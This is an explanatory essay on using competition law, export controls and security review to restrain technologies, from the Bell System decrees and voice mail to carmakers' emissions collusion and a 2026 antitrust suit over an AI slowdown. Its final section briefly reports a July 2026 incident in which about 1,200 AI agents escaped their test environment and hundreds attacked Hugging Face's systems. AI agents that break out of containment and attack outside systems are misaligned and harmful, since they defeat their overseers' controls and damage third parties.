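# Using competition law, export controls and security review to restrain new technologies, from telephones to AI

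## The three legal tools and how to judge whether they restrained a technology

Governments have repeatedly kept new technologies from users with laws written for other purposes. Competition law protects markets against monopolies and collusion between rivals. Export controls keep goods and knowledge with military uses from adversaries. Security review lets officials examine a product, supplier or purchase for danger to the nation. All three can stop or delay deployment, meaning the release of a technology to users rather than its invention or development. In June 2026, for example, the US government used an export order to take two of Anthropic's AI models offline.

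### Competition law

Americans call competition law antitrust law. Its core is the Sherman Act of 1890, and Congress added two more statutes in 1914. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces these laws alongside the Justice Department. It describes their aim as protecting competition so that firms work efficiently, prices stay low and quality stays high. The statutes are short and general, and judges have worked out most of the detail case by case.

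Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers agreements. When rivals agree to fix prices, divide up markets or rig bids, judges condemn the agreement "per se", accepting no justification. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the parties' market power and the agreement's effect on competition. Suppose two rivals agree to keep a new feature off the market for a year because they think it dangerous. Their reasons would not matter under the per se rule, but under the rule of reason they could at least argue about how the delay affected competition. Allegations of such agreements were central to the cases over car makers' emissions equipment and, in 2026, over AI companies' support for a slowdown.

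Section 2 of the Sherman Act covers a single firm acting alone. Being a monopoly is legal, so courts look for both monopoly power and exclusionary conduct. They typically infer monopoly power from a market share of at least 60% where newcomers find it hard to enter. Exclusionary conduct means shutting rivals out by something other than a better product or business skill. Refusing rivals an essential input can count, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Antitrust Law* (2025), a briefing by the research staff of Congress. A monopoly case can end in a consent decree, a court order that settles the dispute on agreed terms. These decrees can bind a company for decades, as those over the Bell telephone system did.

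Merger control is the most arithmetical part of competition law. The Clayton Act of 1914 prohibits mergers that may substantially lessen competition. The antitrust agencies measure concentration with an index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. Four firms with shares of 30, 30, 30 and 10 give 900 + 900 + 900 + 100 = 2,800. If one of the larger firms buys the smallest, the shares become 40, 30 and 30, and the index rises to 3,400. Under their 2023 guidelines, the agencies presume a merger illegal when it leaves the index above 1,800 after raising it by more than 100 points, so they would presume this one illegal. The firms could still rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that new entrants would keep prices down.

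Who can start a case matters as much as the legal tests. The Justice Department, the FTC, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all sue, and a private plaintiff can collect three times its losses. Price fixing and bid rigging can also bring criminal charges, with up to ten years in prison. Large mergers must wait for a short government review before they close, but monopoly litigation is slow. The Justice Department sued Google over internet search in October 2020; by May 2025 a court had found an illegal monopoly but was still deciding on a remedy. Judges decide these cases, and the loser can appeal. But the threat of a suit can restrain a firm without any judge being involved. The firm's lawyers may advise it not to release a product, and outsiders may never learn why.

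The European Union has added a different sort of rule, the Digital Markets Act, which sets duties in advance for the largest online platforms. Companies have withheld AI features from Europe because of it.

### Export controls

An export control requires a government licence to transfer listed goods, software or technical knowledge to foreign countries or persons. Britain banned the export of textile machinery in 1749 and again in 1782, but prominent Americans, with Alexander Hamilton's encouragement, tried to get the machines anyway (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey 2021, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*). The modern American system dates from 1940. Congress adapted it for peacetime in 1949 and passed the current statute for civilian goods, the Export Control Reform Act, in 2018.

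The State and Commerce Departments keep the main export control lists. State's US Munitions List covers weapons and military equipment. Commerce's list, run by its Bureau of Industry and Security, covers dual-use items, which have both civilian and military applications, and some less sensitive military parts. The Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, gives technical and security advice on licence applications (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Which list a product is on can determine whether it succeeds commercially, so makers of encryption software and commercial satellites fought hard over how their products were classified.

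Commerce can also restrict products that are not on its list. Nearly every item of US origin falls under its regulations, so officials can refuse a licence for an ordinary product because of who will buy it or what the buyer will do with it. The U.S. Code also lets the department notify a single company that it needs a licence, without publishing a rule. Exporters call this notice an is-informed letter, and Commerce has used these letters to stop sales of AI chips to China.

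An export does not have to cross a border. If a company in California shows controlled technology to an engineer who holds a foreign passport, the law treats this as an export to the engineer's country, known as a deemed export. The rule does not cover permanent residents or naturalised citizens, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports*. Deemed exports accounted for only 4% of the bureau's licence applications in 2019, or 1,320 cases, and about 44% of those concerned Chinese nationals. For a technology company with an international staff, the rule means that export controls can affect who may work there.

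On paper, the licensing process is quick. The bureau has nine days to make a first assessment. The State, Defense and Energy departments then have 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and a department that doesn't respond is treated as having agreed. Disagreements go through three interagency bodies, all within 90 days, after which a dissenting department can appeal to the President, who has no deadline. In practice, power is shared more loosely than these rules suggest. In 2025 the GAO, Congress's audit office, criticised the bureau for removing conditions from licences without consulting the departments that had reviewed them.

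Export licensing has also slowed. The bureau reported an average of 38 days for 2023. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, surveyed firms between January and March 2026 for *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, and 56% of those that answered reported an average wait of more than 180 days. Only 31 firms answered, most of them in the chip industry, and the survey reached them through trade associations that want faster licensing, so the true average across all exports is probably lower. But several firms independently described applications for China that sat at the last stage awaiting instructions from the bureau's leadership, and such delays restrain a technology even if the bureau never refuses a license.

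The government has to prove very little compared with a competition case. When the bureau denies a licence, it must state the legal basis and explain what changes might alter the answer. The exporter's best counter-argument is often foreign availability, the extent to which buyers can get an equivalent product from a country that does not apply the control. Congress has directed officials to consider this since 1969. Under the current regulations, an exporter can sometimes overturn a denial by showing that a non-US source offers an item of comparable quality in quantities large enough to make the control ineffective.

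Courts offer much less help. U.S. law exempts most export-control decisions from the general statute that gives the public a say on new rules and lets judges set aside unreasonable agency action. A company can still claim that the department exceeded its powers or broke the Constitution, but such claims seldom succeed. FedEx made both claims and lost on appeal in 2022. Ignoring the rules is risky, since criminal violations carry up to 20 years in prison.

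### Security review

Depending on the type of security review, officials examine the buyer of a company, the supplier of a technology, or the product itself.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), made up of nine senior officials under the Treasury Secretary, reviews foreign takeovers of American businesses and some smaller stakes in firms that handle critical technology, infrastructure or personal data. It has 45 days for a review and 45 more for an investigation, with a possible 15-day extension, and the President then has 15 days to decide. To block a deal, the President must find credible evidence that the foreign owner might act to impair national security, and must also find that no other law deals adequately with the risk.

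Outright bans are rare. Presidents had prohibited 11 transactions by August 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026), and the government never enforced two of those orders. Conditions are more common. Companies filed 207 full notices in 2025. The committee attached conditions in 25 of those cases, and the parties abandoned the deal in seven. Courts cannot review the president's decisions, according to the reference site PolicyRisk, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that one blocked buyer, the Chinese-owned wind-farm company Ralls, had a right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it.

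CFIUS can change who owns a technology but has little power over sales. A 2019 executive order gave the Commerce Department that power over information and communications technology from "foreign adversaries", which include China and Russia. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Information and Communications Technology and Services (ICTS) Rule and Review Process* (2023), CFIUS might stop a foreign firm from buying an American chip maker, while Commerce could stop an American company from buying individual chips from a firm in an adversary country. Commerce must find an "undue or unacceptable risk", and the parties have 30 days to answer its initial finding. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Final Determination*, the final decision is due within 180 days of the initial finding, unless the Secretary alone decides to take longer. The power rests on emergency legislation,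 so the export statute's exemption from ordinary court review does not cover it. Governments have used supplier reviews of this kind against Chinese 5G equipment and connected cars.

A different statute lets departments exclude a supplier from their own systems, and a 2026 case under it was a rare test of how closely judges will examine a security finding. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its AI model Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 3 March Secretary of War Pete Hegseth declared the company a significant supply chain risk and found that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. His department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department. Anthropic sued, and in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) the D.C. Circuit, the federal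 appeals court in Washington, upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The statute covers the risk that a person may "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation whatever the motive, as the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains.

A month earlier a court in California had struck down a parallel designation under another law, whose definition requires sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". The court also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The two courts reached opposite results largely because the laws were worded differently. Neither designation affected sales to the general public.

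Approval before release is the bluntest form, because a product that lacks permission cannot be sold to anyone. Most radio-equipped devices need authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before they can be imported or sold in the United States. The FCC may not authorise anything on its Covered List of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. It relies on other agencies to assess the danger. On 20 March 2026 security agencies sent it a finding that cited the role of foreign-made routers in recent cyberattacks on American infrastructure. Three days later the FCC (2026) added every router produced abroad to the list, except those that the Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security approves. In July it did the same for connected power inverters and mobile robots. The July ban covers only new models, and devices with an existing authorisation may stay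 on sale, according to Mondaq's *The FCC Reaches Deeper Into The Grid* (2026).

This speed has made the list the preferred tool. Jeydel (2026) observes in *How FCC Covered List Blitz Is Sidelining Commerce Dept* that Commerce's supply-chain office has imposed no new restrictions since the second Trump administration began. Judges can review the commission's orders, and in 2024 an appeals court upheld its ban on two Chinese camera makers but ruled that its definition of the "critical infrastructure" the ban protected was too broad. China requires a security assessment of chatbots before release, and the US government has reviewed new AI models since June 2026.

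The biggest practical difference among these laws may be who bears the cost of delay. A company can usually keep selling its product during a competition case. If it needs a licence or approval first, it loses sales for every week officials don't respond, at least once the deadlines have little force.

### Judging the effect

Slowing a technology was seldom the stated aim of these tools. The U.S. Code's *Statement of policy* on export controls allows them only to the extent necessary, and only after officials have fully considered the effect on the American economy. The same statute directs the President to maintain the country's lead in science and technology. CFIUS may consider only national security. The router decision was partly meant to bring factories home. Officials therefore rarely set a target for delay, so whether a law restrained a technology has to be judged afterwards from what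 happened to the product.

Judging whether a law restrained a technology starts with what the law held back and for how long. Often it held back less than the headlines suggested, such as a single feature or sales to one country, while everyone else could buy as before. The next question is whether the technology stopped, arrived late, or only moved to other suppliers. In the CSIS survey, 88% of firms said that foreign competitors made comparable products, so a customer turned away by American rules may buy elsewhere. In that case the rules hurt the American seller but hardly restrain the technology.

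It also matters who got around the limit. Lawful avoidance can be as important as smuggling, and a fifth of the firms in the survey were reorganising their business to stay clear of certain controlled categories. The last question is why the limit ended. A court may have struck it down, a government may have traded it away in a negotiation, or the product may have become so common that the rule no longer restrained anybody. The reason matters because a limit that officials gave up while it still worked is a different kind of evidence from one that had already failed.

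The counterfactual problem underlies all four. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the law. In an invented example, an American company plans to launch a pocket translator in January 2020, but a licensing rule gets in the way and the device goes on sale in January 2023. The battery also overheats, and the engineers do not fix it until January 2021, so the launch would have slipped by a year anyway. The rule therefore delays users' access by two years. If a foreign firm sells an equally good translator from July 2021, the rule delays users' access by only six months, although it still delays the American company by two years.

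In real cases, the two causes can mix. The engineers may have taken a year over the battery because there was no hurry while the licence was pending, in which case the rule caused some of that delay as well. The usual evidence is indirect and includes launch dates in countries without the rule, internal company documents, and the progress of rivals the rule did not bind. It needs careful handling, since a company that shipped late has a reason to blame the regulator.

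## The Bell System decrees and the delay of voice mail, 1949–1996

In the 1950s the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) controlled 98% of the country's long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of its local ones. Its local operating companies bought their equipment from a sister company, Western Electric, which had more than 90% of the equipment market. Western Electric built on the research of Bell Laboratories, where scientists had invented the transistor in 1947. Americans called the group the Bell System. Two consent decrees, agreed in 1956 and 1982, limited the businesses it could enter for a total of forty years.

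### The 1949 suit and the 1956 decree

The Justice Department sued AT&T in January 1949 under the Sherman Act. It accused the company of shutting rivals out of the telephone equipment market by having its operating companies buy only from Western Electric and by refusing to license its patents. The department wanted to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split it into three competing firms. It also wanted the operating companies to buy equipment through competitive bidding and AT&T to license its patents at reasonable royalties.

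The Defense Department relied on Bell Laboratories for military research. With the department's support, AT&T got the antitrust case frozen in early 1952 on the grounds that the Korean War effort needed the company. After President Eisenhower took office, his attorney general asked AT&T to propose concessions that would do it "no real injury", according to *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017). AT&T sent in a list in June 1954, and the decree of 24 January 1956 followed the list's general outline.

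The decree let AT&T keep Western Electric. It required AT&T to license all its existing patents royalty-free to anyone who asked, except three large firms that already had cross-licensing deals with it. This covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all American patents then in force. AT&T could charge reasonable royalties on later patents but could not refuse a licence. The decree also barred the company from any business other than telecommunications. A House subcommittee that investigated the settlement called it "devoid of merit" in 1959, since the Bell System could still buy its equipment from itself.

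### Computers, Unix and the transistor

Computers were the biggest market that the decree closed to AT&T. The company could build computerised switches for its own network but could not sell general-purpose computers to businesses, so IBM and others grew without competition from it. The restriction lasted until the second decree replaced it in 1984. AT&T then went into computers, bought the computer maker NCR in 1991 and spun it off at the end of 1996 after heavy losses. This suggests that computer buyers may not have missed much, although AT&T's results after a 28-year delay are weak evidence of how it would have done had it entered at the start.

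The same restriction helped spread Unix, an operating system that Bell Laboratories researchers developed in 1969. Because AT&T could not run a software business, it licensed the source code to universities for a small fee, without support. Programmers at Berkeley and elsewhere rewrote and extended it. Once AT&T was free to sell software, it turned Unix into a commercial product and charged far more for it.

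The transistor began to spread before the decree, though people often credit the decree with that too. AT&T started licensing its transistor patents on standard terms in 1952, four years before the decree, for an advance of $25,000 against future royalties. More than 30 companies signed up after a nine-day conference at which Bell engineers explained how to make the devices. The founders of Sony took a licence in 1953 and used it to build a pocket radio. Jack Kilby, later a co-inventor of the integrated circuit, learned the technology on a Bell course.

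Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2021), in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, compared the transistor patents with similar patents from other firms. After 1952, citations of the transistor patents by other inventors rose by about 135% of the comparison group's average. They did not jump again when the decree cut the royalty to zero in 1956. The exact size of the effect is doubtful because it is hard to find a fair comparison for an invention like the transistor, but the timing is clear. The pending lawsuit probably did more to spread the transistor than the decree that ended it. AT&T's managers did not want to draw attention to their market power by charging high prices while the government was trying to break up the company. Some Bell engineers also hoped to learn from what other firms did with the device, so the lawsuit may not have been the only cause.

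### What the free patents did

Watzinger and colleagues tested the decree's effect on the rest of Bell's patents by counting how often later patents from other companies cited them, because an inventor who builds on a patent has to cite it even if the licence is free. They matched each Bell patent with other firms' patents published in the same year, in the same technology class, and with the same number of citations in the five years before 1949. They left out Bell patents published after the lawsuit began, in case AT&T had changed its patenting in response. That left 4,533 Bell patents and 70,180 others for comparison.

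Until 1954 other companies cited the Bell patents and the comparison group about equally often, and a Bell patent received about 0.18 citations a year. Patents attract fewer citations as they age, and the decline in the comparison group implies that Bell patents would otherwise have received 0.115 a year between 1955 and 1960. They received 0.135. The difference of 0.02 is 17% of 0.115, which is the study's main figure. This amounts to fewer than a thousand extra citations in total. The economists estimate that the extra inventions were worth up to $5.7 billion in today's dollars, but that assumes that nobody would have made any of them without the free licences.

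The 17% comes from the 2017 working paper. The journal version, by Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), also found a lasting increase in innovation. The working paper dated the increase from 1955, when companies could already have known the settlement's terms, whereas *Antitrust and innovation* (2021), the American Economic Association's summary of the published article, dates it from 1956. Nagler and colleagues repeated the analysis without the transistor patents and again estimated about 17%.

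The best evidence that the decree caused the rise in citations to Bell patents is that citations did not rise among four companies that gained nothing from it. The decree excluded only General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse from the free licences, and ITT already shared patents with Bell. Together the four accounted for 12% of all these citations. Former Bell employees and their co-inventors did not account for the increase. About 70% of it came from individual inventors and small, young companies, which often had no patents of their own to trade for a Bell licence.

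Nearly all of the increase was outside telecommunications, in fields such as measuring instruments, audio equipment and motor vehicles. But the government had sued to open the market for telephone equipment, which accounted for 42% of the patents. A rival could now copy a Bell telephone without paying, but the operating companies refused to connect any telephone that Western Electric hadn't made. Stanley Barnes, who handled the case, had said in 1954 that compulsory licences at reasonable rates would be "only good window dressing" in the telephone business.

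The decree also led AT&T to shift its research towards telephones, the only field in which it could still sell products. The staff of Bell Laboratories still doubled, from 6,000 in 1950 to 12,000 in 1960. Regulators set AT&T's telephone prices to cover its costs plus a return on investment, so the company had little reason to spend less.

### The break-up and the ban on information services

Complaints about AT&T continued through the 1960s. Makers of telephone equipment and new long-distance companies such as MCI said that the Bell System would not connect them to its local networks. The Justice Department sued again in 1974. The Defense Department again asked for a settlement, but this time William Baxter, the head of the antitrust division, promised to litigate "to the eyeballs". In January 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies.

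The break-up took effect on 1 January 1984. AT&T kept its long-distance service, Western Electric and Bell Laboratories, and gained the right to enter other businesses. The local companies became seven independent regional firms, which had to give every long-distance company equal access to their networks. The decree barred the regional firms from long-distance service, from making equipment and from "information services", a category that included voice mail. The reasoning was that a company controlling the only telephone line into a house could favour its own services over its rivals'.

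This decree did open the equipment market. The Bell companies bought 92% of their equipment from Western Electric before the break-up and 58% by 1986. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, compared patenting in Bell's fields with patenting in similar fields where Bell was not active. American inventors filed 19% more telecommunications patents a year because of the break-up, with a margin of error from 7% to 31%. Bell's successor companies filed 24% fewer patents than expected, but no fewer of the most important ones. Overall, the second decree probably sped up telephone technology, even though it kept seven large companies out of some parts of it.

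Judge Harold Greene supervised the decree and loosened it in stages. From March 1988 the regional companies could transmit information services but not supply the content. In 1991, after an appeals court told him to apply a more lenient test, he lifted the ban on content. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 replaced the decree. It let the regional companies sell long-distance service to their own customers once they met a 14-point checklist for opening their local networks to competitors.

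### Who delayed voice mail?

These rules covered voice mail, among other services. With voice mail, the telephone company stores messages in its own exchange, so customers need no machine at home and callers can leave a message even when the line is busy. AT&T proposed the service in the late 1970s and applied to the FCC in 1981 for permission to run it together with ordinary local service. The FCC refused because it wanted AT&T to run such services separately from its regulated telephone business.

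The FCC worried about cross-subsidy. If AT&T bought $10 million of equipment for voice mail but recorded $6 million of it as a cost of local telephone service, the regulator would raise telephone rates to cover the $6 million, and AT&T could undercut voice mail rivals that paid for all their own equipment. AT&T answered that a separate voice mail system would take three years to design and cost a great deal more. The FCC decided that separation was technically possible and gave the extra cost little weight, according to the MIT economist Hausman (1997) in *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications*.

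The FCC reversed its position in 1986, but by then the local telephone companies were independent of AT&T and the decree barred them from offering voice mail. They launched it in 1990.

| Period | The FCC | The decree |
|---|---|---|
| 1981–1983 | Refused voice mail run together with telephone service | Not yet in effect |
| 1984–1986 | Still refused | Barred the regional companies |
| 1986–March 1988 | Dropped its objection | Still barred them |
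| From March 1988 | Approved the companies' plans | Allowed them to transmit the service |

Hausman's introduction puts the delay of voice mail at about ten years, counting from the first proposal. Later in the paper he says five to seven years, which is more believable because the technology was not ready until the early 1980s.

The FCC was the only obstacle to voice mail for about the first three years, and the decree was the only one for about the last two. In between, either would have been enough to block it. Without the decree, the local companies could have started preparing in 1986 instead of 1988 and might have launched in 1988. The decree's share of the delay is therefore about two years, and perhaps less, because the FCC did not begin approving detailed plans until 1988. The FCC's share is harder to estimate. Without its refusal, AT&T might have launched in the early 1980s, but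 the local companies would then have needed an exception from the court to continue the service after 1984. The decree also prevented AT&T from getting around the FCC's refusal by building a separate system, because a system started in 1981 would have been finished in about 1984, just as the decree's ban took effect.

### What the delay cost

Hausman tried to estimate how much the delay cost consumers. His method treats a missing product as one whose price is so high that nobody buys it. Introducing the product is then like cutting its price from the "virtual price", the lowest price at which demand would be zero, to its actual level. An economist who can estimate the virtual price can calculate the gain to consumers, which is the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they do pay.

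Hausman estimated that nobody would pay more than about $13 a month for voice mail, and the average price was $8. If the demand curve is a straight line, subscribers' gains are spread evenly from about $5 a month down to almost nothing, so the average is $2.50 a month, or $30 a year. With 16 million subscribers, the total is $480 million a year.

Hausman regarded this as a lower bound. His preferred estimate assumes that a 1% rise in price always cuts demand by the same percentage, called the price elasticity. He estimated an elasticity of 1.61 from prices and subscriptions in 18 states between 1991 and 1994. Leaving aside the effect of income, the consumers' gain then equals their spending divided by 0.61, the elasticity minus one. After adjusting for income, he put the gain at $1.27 billion for 1994. A third estimate, which assumed that a small business would pay up to $25 a month to avoid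 renting a second line, was $2.1 billion. The estimates differ widely, mostly because of their assumptions about what people would do at prices that no company ever charged.

Hausman applied the same method to mobile phones, which reached American customers in 1983, although the technology was good enough to start service in the early 1970s. The delay came from the FCC rather than a decree, as the agency spent years deciding whether to license AT&T alone, its competitors alone, or both. Hausman put the delay at seven to ten years. Meanwhile, Scandinavia and Japan had mobile service that used Bell Laboratories' inventions. He estimated that by 1994 mobile phones were worth about $50 billion a year to American consumers, or $24 billion assuming a straight-line demand curve.

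To calculate the larger mobile figure, Hausman had to stop at the prices of 1985, the first year in his data, because the elasticity of demand was only about 0.5 and the formula gives an infinite gain when elasticity is below one. To estimate the cost of the delay, he assumed that phones in 1983 would have cost 50% more than in 1994, and calculated that consumers lost $33.5 billion in 1983. If demand had also been half as large, the loss would have been $16.7 billion.

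The journal printed two replies. The economist Ariel Pakes doubted much of the statistical work. Hausman's model did not directly include the price of answering machines, the obvious alternative to voice mail. Pakes also suspected the method for separating supply from demand might have picked up nationwide changes in demand. But he found the simple triangle estimate convincing, since it is easy to believe that the keenest customer would pay $5 a month more than the going price. He thought a loss of $1 billion a year was, if anything, too low, because answering machines were worse in the 1980s and voice mail might have led telephone companies to cut the price of calls.

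Gregory Rosston, then the FCC's deputy chief economist, objected that Hausman had assumed nothing else would have been different without the delay. A mobile handset cost $2,600 in 1983 and $250 in 1991, so phones launched in the early 1970s might have cost far more than 50% above the 1994 price. The FCC's plans of 1974 and 1975 would also have given the whole service to one company, whereas two companies competed in each city after the delay. Rosston suggested that the FCC might have withheld permission for voice mail in order to press the telephone companies to open their networks to rivals. Hausman replied that this made consumers "the ultimate pawns in the regulatory game".

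Rosston's point about handset prices is serious, but it weakens the mobile estimate more than the voice mail one, because by 1988 voice mail was two years from launch and its technology was largely in place. Hausman had also testified for the local telephone companies in another FCC case, so his criticism of regulators should be read with some care. But unlike the FCC, he had figures on cross-subsidy. He put the possible efficiency loss at under $100,000 and the gain from the service at more than $1 billion. Rosston accepted that the efficiency loss was probably small, but warned that telephone customers could still have lost a lot of money to the companies.

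### One firm or the whole technology

A consent decree binds only the company that signs it, while an agreement between rivals can keep a product out of a whole industry. For most of these forty years, the decrees therefore held back AT&T but not the technology as a whole. Other firms sold computers while AT&T could not, and some of them used its patents.

The FCC had expected other companies to offer voice mail to homes and small businesses if AT&T did not, but Hausman reports that they never did. Large companies could install their own systems and households could buy an answering machine, but a service that worked inside the local exchange needed the cooperation of the company that owned the exchange. In most places that was a Bell company, so restricting the Bell System limited everyone's access to the service.

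## When competitors agree to hold a technology back: car emissions and the 2026 AI lawsuit

Unlike the Bell decrees, an agreement among rivals can hold a technology back across a whole industry. Competition law forbids most such agreements, so here it works against efforts to restrain technology. American and German carmakers both faced competition cases over equipment that would have made their cars cleaner. Four AI companies now face a similar accusation, but they allegedly agreed to slow a technology down because it might be dangerous.

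### Smog devices, 1953–1969

In the early 1950s Arie Haagen-Smit, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology, showed that car exhaust was causing much of the smog over Los Angeles. In response, the American carmakers ran a joint research programme through their trade association, and in 1955 they signed a cross-licensing pact that let each of them use the others' patents on pollution-control devices without paying. Such a pact can spread a good device quickly, but it also removes most of the reward for inventing one, because the inventor's rivals get it free.

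The Justice Department sued the Automobile Manufacturers Association, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors on 10 January 1969, ten days before President Johnson left office. It accused them of conspiring since 1953 to avoid competing over pollution control. According to the government, the companies had agreed to install new devices only on a date that suited all of them, to limit publicity about their research, and to jointly evaluate any patents outside inventors offered them.

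The government also alleged that the companies delayed a valve that sends fumes leaking from the engine back inside to burn. It said they could have fitted the valve to cars nationwide for the 1962 model year but agreed to wait until 1963, and then put off an improved version. It also said that in early 1964 they agreed to try to keep exhaust controls off California's cars until the 1967 models, although they could have fitted them a year earlier.

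The 1964 plan failed. California law required exhaust controls once a state board had certified two workable devices, and in June 1964 the board certified four, all from companies outside the car industry. The carmakers then announced that they could meet the standard on their 1966 models after all.

This episode helps explain why the companies would have agreed. Almost all the benefit of a cleaner exhaust goes to people other than the driver who pays for it, so competition for customers would probably not have sold many devices. The bigger threat to the carmakers was that one of them would prove a device practical, because regulators could then require it from all of them. If that is right, the agreement worked mainly by keeping regulators unsure of what was possible.

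The Nixon administration settled the case in September 1969, and a federal court approved the consent decree the next month. The companies admitted nothing. They promised not to conspire to delay pollution controls, and they agreed to license the patents in their pool royalty-free to anyone. They also agreed to stop exchanging confidential research on the devices and making joint statements to regulators about emission standards without permission. Critics had wanted a trial, because the settlement kept the grand jury's evidence secret. No court ever decided whether the conspiracy had existed. By the government's account, each device was delayed by about a year, but the valve's delay affected new cars across most of the country.

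### Diesel exhaust, 2009–2014

Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Carmakers can remove most of them by injecting a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, into the exhaust. Injecting more makes the exhaust cleaner, but the car then needs a bigger tank or more frequent refills.

On 8 July 2021 the European Commission, which enforces the EU's competition law, ruled that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had colluded over this system from June 2009 to October 2014. At regular technical meetings they agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills. They also exchanged sensitive information about their plans. Each company therefore knew that the others would not compete by cleaning exhaust beyond the legal minimum, although the Commission found that all of them had the technology to do so.

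Volkswagen paid €502 million and BMW €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had reported the cartel. The companies admitted their part and settled. The Commission had never before punished a cartel purely for limiting technical development, so it reduced the fines by a fifth.

The carmakers could not defend themselves by arguing that the law did not require cleaner exhaust. Regulations set a minimum, and agreeing to do no more than the minimum is still agreeing not to compete. Because EU law prohibits such agreements for their purpose, the Commission did not have to calculate how much this one had increased air pollution. As a result, nobody has shown how much cleaner the cars would have been without it, and buyers might have disliked large tanks enough to limit the improvement anyway.

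The Commission also told the companies that they could agree on a common shape for the AdBlue filler neck, quality standards for the fluid, and a shared software platform for dosing it. Competitors may therefore agree on how a safety system fits together, but each must decide independently how well its own will perform.

Companies can also face an antitrust investigation for agreeing to do more than the law requires. In July 2019, while the Trump administration was preparing to loosen national greenhouse gas limits for cars, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to meet stricter ones. The Justice Department opened an antitrust inquiry that summer and dropped it in February 2020.

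### Why safety is no defence

The German and American carmakers had allegedly held back technology that protected the public. A company that slows down a dangerous product could claim, by contrast, that it is protecting the public. American courts have rejected a version of this claim.

The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. When the Justice Department sued, the society argued that bidding on price would lead to cheap, careless designs that endangered the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 without deciding whether the society was right about the danger. It held that under the rule of reason, judges ask only whether a restraint helps or harms competition, because Congress has already decided that competition serves the public. Exceptions for dangerous goods and services, the Court said,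 would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute". Professional rules that make a market work better, such as a ban on deceptive bids, could still be lawful, but engineers who thought competition itself was dangerous would have to take that argument to Congress.

### The September 2026 lawsuit

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), were that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their own successors and that progress had sped up sharply since the summer. He also pointed to a July incident in which AI agents escaped their test environment. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 agents escaped, most of them running on an unreleased OpenAI model, and hundreds attacked the systems of Hugging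 Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Amodei wanted each company to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and committed Anthropic to this at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, though he did not propose that they stop training models. Finally, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. He wrote that some of the coordination among companies was "legally challenging" and would need government support, and he asked for a "narrow waiver" of competition law covering certain safety conversations.

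The heads of three rivals responded the same day. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and promised to give independent evaluators access. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the chatbot Grok, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. These were short posts rather than commitments, and Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

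Two days later Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been talking to Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The talks appeared to be about cooperating on safety rather than a broader agreement to slow down, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which retells a Bloomberg report.

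On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in the federal court for northern California. They allege that the companies broke section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to improve their products more slowly than they would have in competition. They claim this harmed subscribers because a subscription is worth less if the model behind it improves more slowly. The plaintiffs want to represent every individual in the United States who has bought a subscription since 12 September. They are asking for triple damages and an order forbidding the companies to carry out joint limits on the speed of development, computing power, training or release dates.

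The plaintiffs argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which closely follows the Supreme Court's reasoning about the engineers. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, that they do not object to any company slowing down by itself for safety. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they also do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or a regulator for rules, or asking for an antitrust exemption. American courts generally protect joint lobbying.

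Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the plaintiffs rely entirely on public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes. They argue that Amodei's essay was an offer and that his rivals accepted it in their replies. They also cite a July 2026 statement in which senior staff at several AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's decision not to wait for one as evidence of intent.

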